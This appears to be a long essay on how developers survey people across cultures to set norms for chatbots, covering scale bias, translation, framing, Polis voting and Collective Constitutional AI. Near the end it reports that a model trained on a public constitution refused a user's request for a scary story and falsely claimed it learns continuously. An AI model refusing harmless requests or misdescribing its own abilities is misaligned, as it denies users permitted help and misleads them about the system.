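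Suppose two groups rate the rule "A chatbot should leave out moral comment unless the user asks for it" from −10 to +10, and the average underlying view in both is +4. Group A has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, so its average answer is 4. Group B also has a loading of 1, but its members tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, which gives an intercept of 2 and an average answer of 6. A developer who adopts only rules that average at least 5 in every group would conclude that A rejects the rule and B accepts it, although their average underlying views are the same.

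Group B's habit is called acquiescence. Organisers can correct for it by also asking about the opposite rule, "A chatbot should add moral comment even when nobody asks". Both groups' underlying view of this rule is −4, so group A answers −4 and group B answers −2. Subtracting each group's answer on the opposite rule from its answer on the original rule, then halving the result, gives 4 for both groups.

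This correction fails for extreme responding, the habit of choosing the ends of a scale, because that habit changes the loading. If group B had an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1.5, it would answer +6 to the rule and −6 to its opposite, and the corrected score would still be 6. Organisers could rescale each person's answers by the spread of those answers, but this would also erase real differences in how strongly people feel.

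Rankings avoid both habits because they don't depend on how a rater uses a scale. But a ranking doesn't show whether the rater finds either answer acceptable. Kirk and colleagues used sliders in PRISM partly to capture how strongly people felt, and acknowledged that slider scores are harder to compare between people.

A fair comparison requires measurement equivalence, which has three levels. At the lowest, the same set of questions reflects the same underlying view in each group, but the loadings and intercepts may differ. If the loadings are also equal, researchers can compare patterns, such as whether religious people want less moral comment than secular people in both Senegal and the United States. Comparing the two countries' averages requires equal intercepts as well. Researchers test for each level by asking several questions about the same view, fitting the model with the loadings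 or intercepts held equal, and checking whether the fit becomes noticeably worse. A project that asks only one question per norm can't run these tests.

### Translation

A poor translation can break equivalence by itself. A French version of the rule for Senegal might render "moral comment" as "commentaire moralisateur", which suggests preaching. More people would then agree to leave it out, which would raise the intercept. A common check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the French into English without seeing the original. If the phrase came back as "moralising comment", organisers would notice the mistake. But a back-translation can match the original word for word even when the French sounds odd to ordinary readers, so organisers should also ask some respondents to explain each question in their own words.

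PRISM, D3CODE and OpenAI's survey avoided translation by working in English, but this excludes most of the world's population. Those who do take part may still understand the questions differently. Davani and colleagues let raters say that they did not understand a comment. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said this about roughly 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam. It seems unlikely that raters in China understood English social media better than raters in the United States did. Some raters may have guessed rather than admit confusion, and the results would include their guesses.

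### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues developed a way to measure differences in scale use directly. Respondents answer a question about themselves, then answer the same question about several invented people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. Because all respondents rate the same invented people, differences in those ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

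One set of vignettes describes five people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". The other three fall in between. Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to address issues that matter to them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

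King and colleagues used these questions in China and Mexico. The documentation for their dataset, *mexchn*, lists 371 respondents in China and 551 in Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had voted their long-ruling party out of the presidency in 2000. The order reversed when the researchers used the vignettes to adjust the answers.

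For example, a woman in China might rate herself as having "some say" and Moses as having "a lot of say", while a woman in Mexico rates herself as having "little say" and Moses as having "no say at all". The Chinese woman gives herself the higher rating, but she places herself below Moses, while the Mexican woman places herself above him.

The method assumes that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for herself as for the invented people, and that all respondents understand the vignettes in the same way. The first assumption fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters apply a stricter standard to themselves before claiming "a lot of say".

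For AI norms, organisers could show raters three sample answers about polygyny, ask how much moral comment each contains, and then ask how much they want. This should work reasonably well, because the amount of comment in a text is the same for everyone. It would not work for asking how acceptable the sample answers are. If raters in Senegal score a blunt answer lower than raters in Ohio do, that may be the disagreement the organisers are looking for, and the correction would remove it.

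Vignettes can also show which countries to compare with caution. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them to measure how scale use varies across nine European countries and to identify countries where it differs from the others. An AI project could use the same method to decide which countries to leave out of a joint average and report separately.

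### How much disagreement country explains

Each D3CODE participant rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Most were social media comments, and five were checks for careless raters. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the average ratings of eight world regions and found significant differences in 25 of the 28 pairs. The averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region around China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

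The regional averages make geography seem more important than it is. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Some of the individual variation reflected moral values. For example, participants who cared more than others in their country about protecting people from harm tended to find the comments more offensive.

So a handful of raters can't represent a country, yet D3CODE guaranteed only three ratings per region for each comment. The 2.9% figure reflects how strict a country's raters are on average, including any habits in how they use the scale. It wouldn't show a difference between two countries that are equally strict overall but object to different comments.

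Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for that kind of disagreement. Their search produced 1,062 candidate papers but only eight datasets, including PRISM and D3CODE, that recorded both raters' demographics and geographical background. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict her ratings even after they accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average.

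The effect was clearer on particular items. The researchers combined the zones into four broad groups and looked for items that only one group would judge unsafe or offensive. About 10% of items in most datasets fit. One was a D3CODE comment attacking the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from a group of more secular countries found it offensive, while all five from a group of more traditional countries did.

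The 10% figure is probably somewhat high, because in most datasets the researchers counted any rating above the lowest as a judgement that the item was unsafe, and accepted groups with as few as three raters. When they required more certainty that only one group objected, the figure fell to about 3%. Even so, a developer whose raters all came from secular countries would not learn that the comment about the Church offends people elsewhere.

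### Models as substitutes for missing raters

Recruiting enough raters in dozens of countries is expensive, so developers may be tempted to have a language model answer for the people they can't reach. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each participant's profile and asked it to play that person. Given the participant's conversations with four models, it identified that participant's favourite in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

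GPT-4o did much better at estimating how popular each model was overall, although it swapped the top two. It did worse when it had to hold the conversations itself, ranking the first model in the list as the best 45% of the time. It also avoided some subjects that participants raised, including abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, where developers most need to know what people want.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate each society's average ratings in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In that study, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations.

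All four models made the societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages was 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on these than on ordinary behaviours such as talking.

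Prompting in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, every model but one gave answers closest to its own portrayal of the United States. For the remaining model, that portrayal was the second-closest match.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its match with their answers, so the make-up of the sample probably doesn't explain its errors. The survey's scenarios are also about how people behave, and opinions about chatbots might be easier or harder to predict.

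Such errors are particularly harmful in a search for shared norms. A model that understates the differences between societies will tend to show agreement where the survey showed none, and a developer relying on it could adopt a default that many people reject.

Saakyan and colleagues tried using models for the more modest task of choosing which items to send to human raters. They trained a small model to separate D3CODE comments that only one cultural group found offensive from comments that every group found acceptable. It scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of divisive comments that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67, so the model would save a developer only a little of the cost of asking people.

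## How the dominant culture's framing shapes questions and answer options

Even if the sample is perfect and everyone uses the scale in the same way, people can only answer the questions they are asked. Framing is the choice of topics, wording, answer options and concepts they have to work with. People from the dominant culture usually make this choice, and participants rarely find out what was left out.

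### Topics, concepts and forced choices

An American team looking for contested customs might pick polygyny in Senegal because it is rare in the United States. A team in Dakar might pick nursing homes for the same reason, and ask whether a chatbot should suggest one to a man whose mother needs care. Even if both teams questioned the same people and reported the answers accurately, they would write rules about different parts of life.

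The concepts used in a survey's questions also affect its results. Many people in both Dakar and Ohio might agree that "A chatbot should respect a user's right to make her own decisions" and that "A chatbot should help a user do what she owes her family". But if the survey contains only the first statement, the developer will report a consensus on individual choice, and family duty will be missing from the rules even though nobody voted against it. UNESCO also made rights the starting point in 1947, when it asked respondents for their views on human rights and enclosed a list of rights.

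A question can also force a trade-off. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses scenarios that set a local custom against one person's wishes. In one, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. In another, a visitor going out with a family in Afghanistan can cover her hair or not. GPT-4o generated the personal wishes and was instructed to make each one conflict with the custom.

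Borah and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way choice leaves out compromise and negotiation. A real guest in India, for example, could ask the host whether to begin. The format also separates custom from personal preference. A guest who would feel rude eating first gives up nothing by waiting, but her answer still counts as putting culture ahead of preference.

### What people would do and what they consider appropriate

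Borah and colleagues put 63 such scenarios to 200 people in five countries. For each scenario, they asked what the participant would personally do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the personal preference over the custom.

| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate | Difference |
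|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

The order of the countries depends on the question. When asked about their own conduct, Brazilians were the most willing to depart from custom and Americans the least. When asked what is appropriate, South Africans ranked first and Indians last. If a project asked only one of these questions, its conclusion about which cultures are permissive would therefore depend on which one it chose.

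The smaller differences may be due to chance. If the countries contributed equally, each percentage is based on about 400 answers from 40 people, and a difference of two to four points is within the margin of error. However, when the researchers compared answers to the same scenarios, the effect of switching questions still varied significantly between countries.

Neither question is about how an AI should behave. A woman in São Paulo might start eating before her host, know that others would disapprove, and still want a chatbot to advise travellers to wait. To answer the second question, she also has to predict what other people think, and she could be wrong. An organiser who wants norms for a chatbot has to ask what the chatbot should do.

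Participants agreed with each other least when the scenario took place in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in a culture they know well. If so, a foreign team is likely to write "In India, guests wait for the host" into a question as a settled fact, when Indians disagree about it.

### The Community Alignment experiment

A rater who chooses among candidate answers can only favour a view that one of them expresses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that draws on the user's faith, and others want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, raters who want a religious answer still have to pick one, and the developer doesn't learn of their preference.

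The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared three answers to each by hand. Two answers took opposite positions on a value and the third was balanced. About 70% of the prompts used one of two value dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

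The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts in a local language, though participants in India could choose English. For each prompt, they chose among the three prepared answers and a fourth that Meta's Llama model had written without special instructions.

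The researchers gave a secular answer 1 point, a balanced answer 0.5 and a traditional answer 0, then averaged each person's choices. Someone who picked the secular answer four times, the balanced one twice and the traditional one once would score 5/7, or about 0.71. They scored self-expression against survival in the same way. In all five countries the scores centred on "balanced", but substantial numbers of people scored towards each corner.

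They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify where each answer fell. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' labels on the prepared answers 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. When the models answered in English, almost all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

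Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest score any model reached on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model gave. The 41% includes people far more secular than any model, so it overstates how well the models matched human preferences.

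The method also disadvantages the models because it scores each person on fewer prompts. Each participant judged about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if the researchers split them evenly, while each model's score averaged all the prompts. With only seven choices, about a quarter of people would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 even if everyone picked among the three prepared answers at random. Some of the spread among people is therefore noise, which the models' averages mostly avoid. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, so the 41% doesn't measure how many people were content with it. The evidence that the models lean the same way is stronger, because chance would not push all 21 in one direction.

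### Asking one model for different answers

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. They can make its choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that this changed the wording more than the point of view, and did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one of four answers expresses a given value. Averaged across the models, ordinary sampling covered traditional values 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time.

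A rough calculation shows how rare traditional answers must be. If a model writes one with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

coverage of four answers = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

Coverage of 15% implies that each answer has about a 4% chance (p) of being traditional. A developer would then need about 23 answers per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one, which is more than any rater would want to read. If the model never gives a traditional answer to some prompts, generating more answers to those prompts won't help.

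Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. They asked one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can write something different. The instruction doesn't mention specific values such as religion or security. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

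A rater who sees 20 such prompts would be offered a traditional answer about 3 times under ordinary sampling and about 12 times under the new method. For survival answers, the figures would be about 6 and about 11. A religious rater who has only three chances to choose a traditional answer will produce data much like a secular rater's, and a reward model trained on their choices will have little data to learn the difference from.

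The researchers tested this by pairing the same opening prompts from PRISM with three different sets of candidate answers. The first set came from repeated runs of a single Llama model, the second was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third was negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. In each set, GPT-4o chose the answers closest to a particular value, simulating a rater with consistent preferences. The researchers then trained models on those choices and compared them with the same models before training.

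With either of the first two versions, the trained models expressed the intended value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With the third, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Using 21 models did not help because their answers all leaned the same way. Real raters are less consistent than GPT-4o was here, so the gain from a human survey might be smaller. GPT-4o also judged the results, though any bias it had would apply to all three versions.

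Meta then used the method to collect the *Community Alignment* dataset from 3,603 paid annotators, who were separate from the 15,000 people in the survey. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. Of the annotators, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different answers and one ordinary one. The organisers pre-selected some prompts, and the annotators wrote others.

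A model still writes these options. Eriksson and colleagues found that newer models understate how much societies differ, and a model asked for "diverse values" may produce an outsider's idea of a religious answer. If a devout Hindu rejects that answer, the developer can't tell whether she dislikes religious advice or just this imitation of it. Having religious people write some of the options would help the developer tell which.

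### Where the value dimensions come from

Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from the World Values Survey, which has for decades asked people in many countries about their values. Zhang and colleagues also used Geert Hofstede's dimension of individual versus collective values for some prompts. Inglehart was American, Welzel is German and Hofstede was Dutch. Their data came from many cultures, but the dimensions researchers find depend on the questions they ask, and Western social scientists largely chose those questions.

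Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two main dimensions don't cover all human values. They chose these dimensions to show a failure: if ordinary sampling can't capture the best-known differences between people, it is unlikely to capture subtler ones. This reasoning holds up, but the improvement from 15% to 60% only shows that the new method covers more of the differences these dimensions describe, and leaves open whether it covers others.

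An AI could advise the grieving user to pray alone or to stay with her relatives through the customary days of mourning. A judge could class both answers as traditional, so a set of answers that included either one would count as covering traditional values. But the choice between them could be the one that matters to two people in Senegal who disagree about how to mourn.

### Whose viewpoint counts as ordinary

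Open questions avoid fixed options, but they can still reflect an outsider's viewpoint. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know which norms apply to everyone and which belong to one culture. Its collection of norms draws on 49 countries, and part of it comes from a survey that asked people living in their native countries to describe behaviour that their culture considers acceptable or unacceptable but that is "potentially unfamiliar to outsiders".

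Participants could write anything that fitted this description. But a Kenyan who thinks keeping promises is her community's most important rule has no reason to mention it, because outsiders already know it. She is being asked to explain what is unusual about Kenya rather than what everyone should do.

Of the 975 "universal" norms in the collection, 647 came from existing AI safety and ethics datasets, 176 from human rights texts and international law, and the rest from medical ethics and psychological theories of values. Customs make up 1,750 of the 2,348 culture-specific norms and none of the universal ones. Liang and colleagues also removed culture-specific norms that overlapped with universal ones, so if a Kenyan described a norm that is also in a human rights declaration, they would keep the declaration's version and drop hers.

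The survey treated Western countries as cultures with peculiar customs too, and the collection has 40 norms each from the United States and Italy. The researchers needed a list of unfamiliar customs to test whether a chatbot wrongly applies norms such as chopstick etiquette to the whole world. But using the collection as evidence of what cultures share would be a mistake.

The norms that reviewers threw out might be a better place to start looking for an overlapping consensus. Three people reviewed each candidate norm, and about a quarter of the candidates failed to get two votes for their label. Many of those in a sample the researchers examined involved hospitality, respect for family or religious rules about food, where a widely held value takes a local form. Liang and colleagues regard leaving them out as a strength because their test needs clear cases.

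### The decolonial critique

Some critics connect these choices to colonialism. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use "coloniality" to mean power relations that outlast colonial rule. They argue that AI can reproduce these relations when people in powerful countries define the problems and values, while people elsewhere supply labour or serve as test subjects. They want both groups to learn from each other. An elicitation that followed their advice would let people in Dakar write questions for people in California as well as answer theirs.

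IBM researcher Kush Varshney extends the critique to training language models in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024). Colonisers changed the moral beliefs of the people they ruled, and he argues that developers repeat this when they train a single morality into a model as if it were correct for everyone. He draws on the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, meaning right and wrong that depend on a person's circumstances, and calls for openness to forms of knowledge that AI development has excluded. His argument counts against badly written surveys and also against having one detailed default for the whole world.

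The same concern applies when someone scores people's answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) introduces a score for how chatbots handle disagreement. Part of it measures whether a chatbot that changes its position does so for a good reason or gives in to pressure from the user. Human coders decide which it was, using a written rubric.

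Suppose a chatbot tells a user in Senegal that polygyny often harms co-wives. The user replies that the elders in her village have considered this and disagree, and the chatbot softens its claim. One coder may treat the elders' judgement as evidence from people who know the village, while another may think the user merely insisted. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a rubric from the machine learning and philosophy communities will hold everyone to those communities' idea of a good reason. They predict that coders using it will mark deference to Indigenous or other non-Western traditions as giving in.

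They did not test this prediction, but their study shows how it could happen. In the pilot, coders disagreed too often about why a chatbot had changed its position. The researchers tightened the rubric so that coders had to quote words from the chatbot's reply to call a change principled, and had to treat unclear cases as giving in. Agreement then reached an acceptable level. But the new rule decided in advance how to score some of the cases the coders had disagreed on, and a coder who saw a good reason in the elders' judgement might now have to score the change as giving in.

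Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three remedies. A project can use a panel of coders with different standards and report a range instead of one score. It can publish the score under each of several stated standards, such as one that accepts only peer-reviewed evidence and one that also accepts lived experience or Indigenous knowledge. Or it can choose coders whose standards match those of the people who will use the chatbot. Publishing a score for each standard seems the most useful for finding shared norms, because a rule that scores well under very different standards depends less on who wrote the rubric.

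Critics of existing surveys can't reasonably demand a neutral questionnaire, because every question frames its subject in some way. A questionnaire from Dakar would also use some concepts and leave out others, and it might reflect the views of educated city people more than those of villagers. But some questionnaires are still better than others. Zhang and colleagues showed that one way of producing answer options left out traditional answers far more often than another did, and they didn't need a neutral viewpoint to measure the difference. A developer can also find out how much its results change when somebody else writes the questions.

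### Testing for the effect of framing

Survey researchers compare wordings with a split ballot, which gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a sample. A developer could do the same with whole questionnaires. It would ask a team in Dakar and a team in Ohio to each write a questionnaire, in its own language, on how a chatbot should answer questions about marriage. Each team would choose its own topics, concepts and answer options. Translators would put both questionnaires into the languages of both countries. In each country, a random half of the participants would get the Dakar version and the other half the Ohio version.

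Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so a consistent difference in their answers must come from the questionnaires or their translation. Both versions would end with the same draft rule, "Add no moral comment unless the user asks for it". Imagine these levels of support:

| | Dakar questionnaire | Ohio questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in Senegal | 70% | 50% |
| Participants in the US | 55% | 52% |

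A developer who used only the Ohio version would conclude that the two countries hold nearly the same view, but the Dakar version shows a gap of 15 points. Switching questionnaires changes Senegalese support by 20 points and American support by only 3, perhaps because the Dakar version reminds Senegalese participants of considerations that the Ohio version leaves out. The developer should conclude that Senegalese opinion on this rule depends heavily on framing, and that it can't yet call the rule shared. It shouldn't assume that 70% is the true figure and 50% the distorted one.

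Reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 people per group, so this design needs about 1,600. OpenAI's survey was too small for such a test within each country, but Meta's sample of 15,000 would have been large enough. The teams could find out which part of the framing matters by swapping one element at a time, such as by pairing the Dakar questions with the Ohio options.

Someone also has to word the common rule at the end, and their framing can shape it. It would be fairer to let each team write a rule from its own results, then ask new participants in both countries to vote on the two rules without knowing which team wrote which. If participants in both Senegal and the United States preferred the Dakar team's rule, the developer would have good reason to use it.

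Liang and colleagues compared question formats on language models. When they asked Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's models, whether each universal norm was universal or specific, it wrongly called 0.5% of them specific. When it had to choose from a list of four countries, "universal" and "none of the above", it failed to choose "universal" for 18.4% of the same norms. When they asked about each country separately, it tied only 1.4% of the norms to any country. People may be less sensitive to format than this model, but a developer that uses models to sort or score norms should try more than one format.

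The closest precedent with people is a study from 1987. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, asked Chinese scholars to list values that were fundamental in Chinese culture, and he and colleagues in 22 countries gave the resulting questionnaire to students. Most of the dimensions that emerged corresponded to ones Hofstede had found earlier when he compared countries using surveys of IBM employees. But the Chinese questionnaire also produced a dimension concerning persistence and thrift that was missing from his results, and it produced nothing like his dimension about tolerance of uncertainty. The two groups of participants were different people and weren't randomly assigned, so the questionnaires may not explain the whole difference. Hofstede later added the new dimension to his own list.

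A split test can also miss framing that both teams share. A sociologist in Dakar who trained in Paris may write much the same questions as one in Ohio, and a small difference between their results would then be falsely reassuring. The developer could reduce this risk by recruiting some writers from outside universities, such as imams, market traders or members of a village women's association. It would also have to let them change the brief, since the developer decided to ask about marriage.

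## Finding agreement by voting on statements

A split ballot shows how much a questionnaire's framing matters, but the developer still picks the topics. Participants can instead write statements themselves and vote on each other's. The best-known tool for this is Polis, free software from 2012 that became famous when the vTaiwan project used it to consult people in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber.

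### How Polis works

An organiser describes the topic and usually supplies some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time, such as "A chatbot should add no moral comment unless the user asks for it", and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit their own for others to vote on.

According to Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops people who cast fewer than seven votes. It then places the participants on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which their votes differ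 most, so people who voted alike end up close together.

Finally, Polis tries splitting the map into two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the split whose clusters are best separated. These clusters are the opinion groups. Polis forms them from the votes alone, without using anyone's country or religion.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis then scores each statement by how well it does in every opinion group. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls this score group-informed consensus; Small and colleagues called it group-aware consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees:

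support in a group = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only three members of a group have voted and all three agreed, the estimate is 80% rather than 100%. In a large group the additions make almost no difference. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score.

Suppose there are three large groups of equal size:

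| Rule for the Senegal prompt | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the harms to wives | 90% | 85% | 10% | 62% | 0.08 |
| Add no moral comment unless asked | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.22 |

An ordinary vote would put the first rule slightly ahead, although nearly everyone in group 3 opposes it. The product puts the second rule well ahead.

But the product doesn't always show whether each group has a majority in favour. A rule with support of 100%, 100% and 22% would also score 0.22. Organisers should therefore publish each group's support next to the score, or at least the lowest figure.

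### The cost of adding countries

The product falls as the number of groups grows, even if opinion stays the same. Support of 85% in every group gives a score of 0.72 with two groups, 0.44 with five and 0.05 with 19. A cut-off that suits one project is therefore far too strict for another with more groups. Taking the nth root of the score, where n is the number of groups, removes this effect and gives 85% in all three cases.

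A developer could ignore the product and require a majority in every country, but adding countries would still make a norm less likely to pass. If a norm has a 90% chance of winning a majority in each country, independently of the others, its chance of winning in all 19 countries of OpenAI's survey is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

Results in different countries aren't independent, because a norm that is popular in one country is more likely to be popular in others. Suppose half the candidate norms are general, such as "be honest", and each has a 99% chance of passing in any given country. The other half are specific, such as "add no moral comment unless asked", and each has an 81% chance. The average is still 90%, but now about 42% of the norms pass in all 19 countries, including 83% of the general norms and only 2% of the specific ones. More norms pass than if the results were independent, but nearly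 all of them are general, so critics could object that the agreement is thin.

Small samples make the test even harder to pass. OpenAI's survey had about 37 participants per country outside the United States. If 60% of people in a country support a norm, a random sample of 37 has about an 89% chance of showing a majority. Sampling errors are independent across countries, so a norm with 60% support in all 18 of those countries would win a majority in every sample only about 13% of the time. A developer who insisted on a majority in every sample would throw out many norms that most people in every country accept. It would be better to report countries with small samples as undecided unless the opposition is clear.

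### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, trained a chatbot on the results of a Polis vote. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography, but the recruitment company's data did not let them match it on race. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter probably left out many people who would encounter chatbots later.

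The researchers modified Polis so that participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution would not give the model any way to report a crime.

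Polis found two opinion groups. The median group-informed consensus score for statements was 0.70, and the highest was 0.96. Two seed statements failed because the groups disagreed about them. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Statements with little support overall included "AI should be an ordained minister".

To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution therefore determined the cut-off score, 0.723, which is roughly what a statement scores with 85% support in both groups.

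They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final public constitution has 75 principles, including the one about "the most good qualities" that *Chain of Alignment* criticised as vague.

Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI to train one model on this text and another on Anthropic's constitution. In this method, a model compares pairs of answers using principles from the constitution, and the developer trains a reward model on those choices instead of on human judgements about which answer is less harmful. The two chatbots had the same training data, prompts and settings, so any consistent difference between them should come from the constitutions.

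### What the public constitution changed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlap. The public one puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Anthropic's has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, while the public one has none. The organisers included "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" among the seed statements participants could vote on, but it isn't in the final text. An American public may leave out protections for foreign users even when the organisers suggest them.

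The two models performed about equally well on most tests:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, in which a model gains points when raters prefer its answer to another model's. The paper calls the last measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't certain which model did better on it. Either way, the 22-point gap is small, since raters would prefer the higher-scoring model in about 53% of comparisons.

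The models differed more on BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including disability, and the researchers think the principle on access may have helped there.

On another test, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. This fits the distinction between a norm and a preference. People with strong political opinions may still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, and a developer who trained it to imitate their opinions would be going against that wish.

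Other answers show what can happen when people vote on a statement without seeing how it affects a model's answers. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a very scary story when a user asked for one. Participants may have been thinking of frightening machines rather than scary stories. Another principle favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether the public model could learn new things, it claimed to improve continuously and to become smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered that new conversations don't change what it knows. The public constitution also has several principles about telling the truth, but they didn't prevent the public model's exaggerated claim.

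Participants did not vote on what the model should do when principles conflict. One of the 75 principles favours going along with a user's questions "without filter", while another rules out advice on breaking the law. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and acknowledged the need for more human input. They also had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that earlier work had not examined how well a model follows any particular principle. The experiment therefore shows that a public vote can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but not that the model does what the voters wanted.

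### Seed statements and moderation

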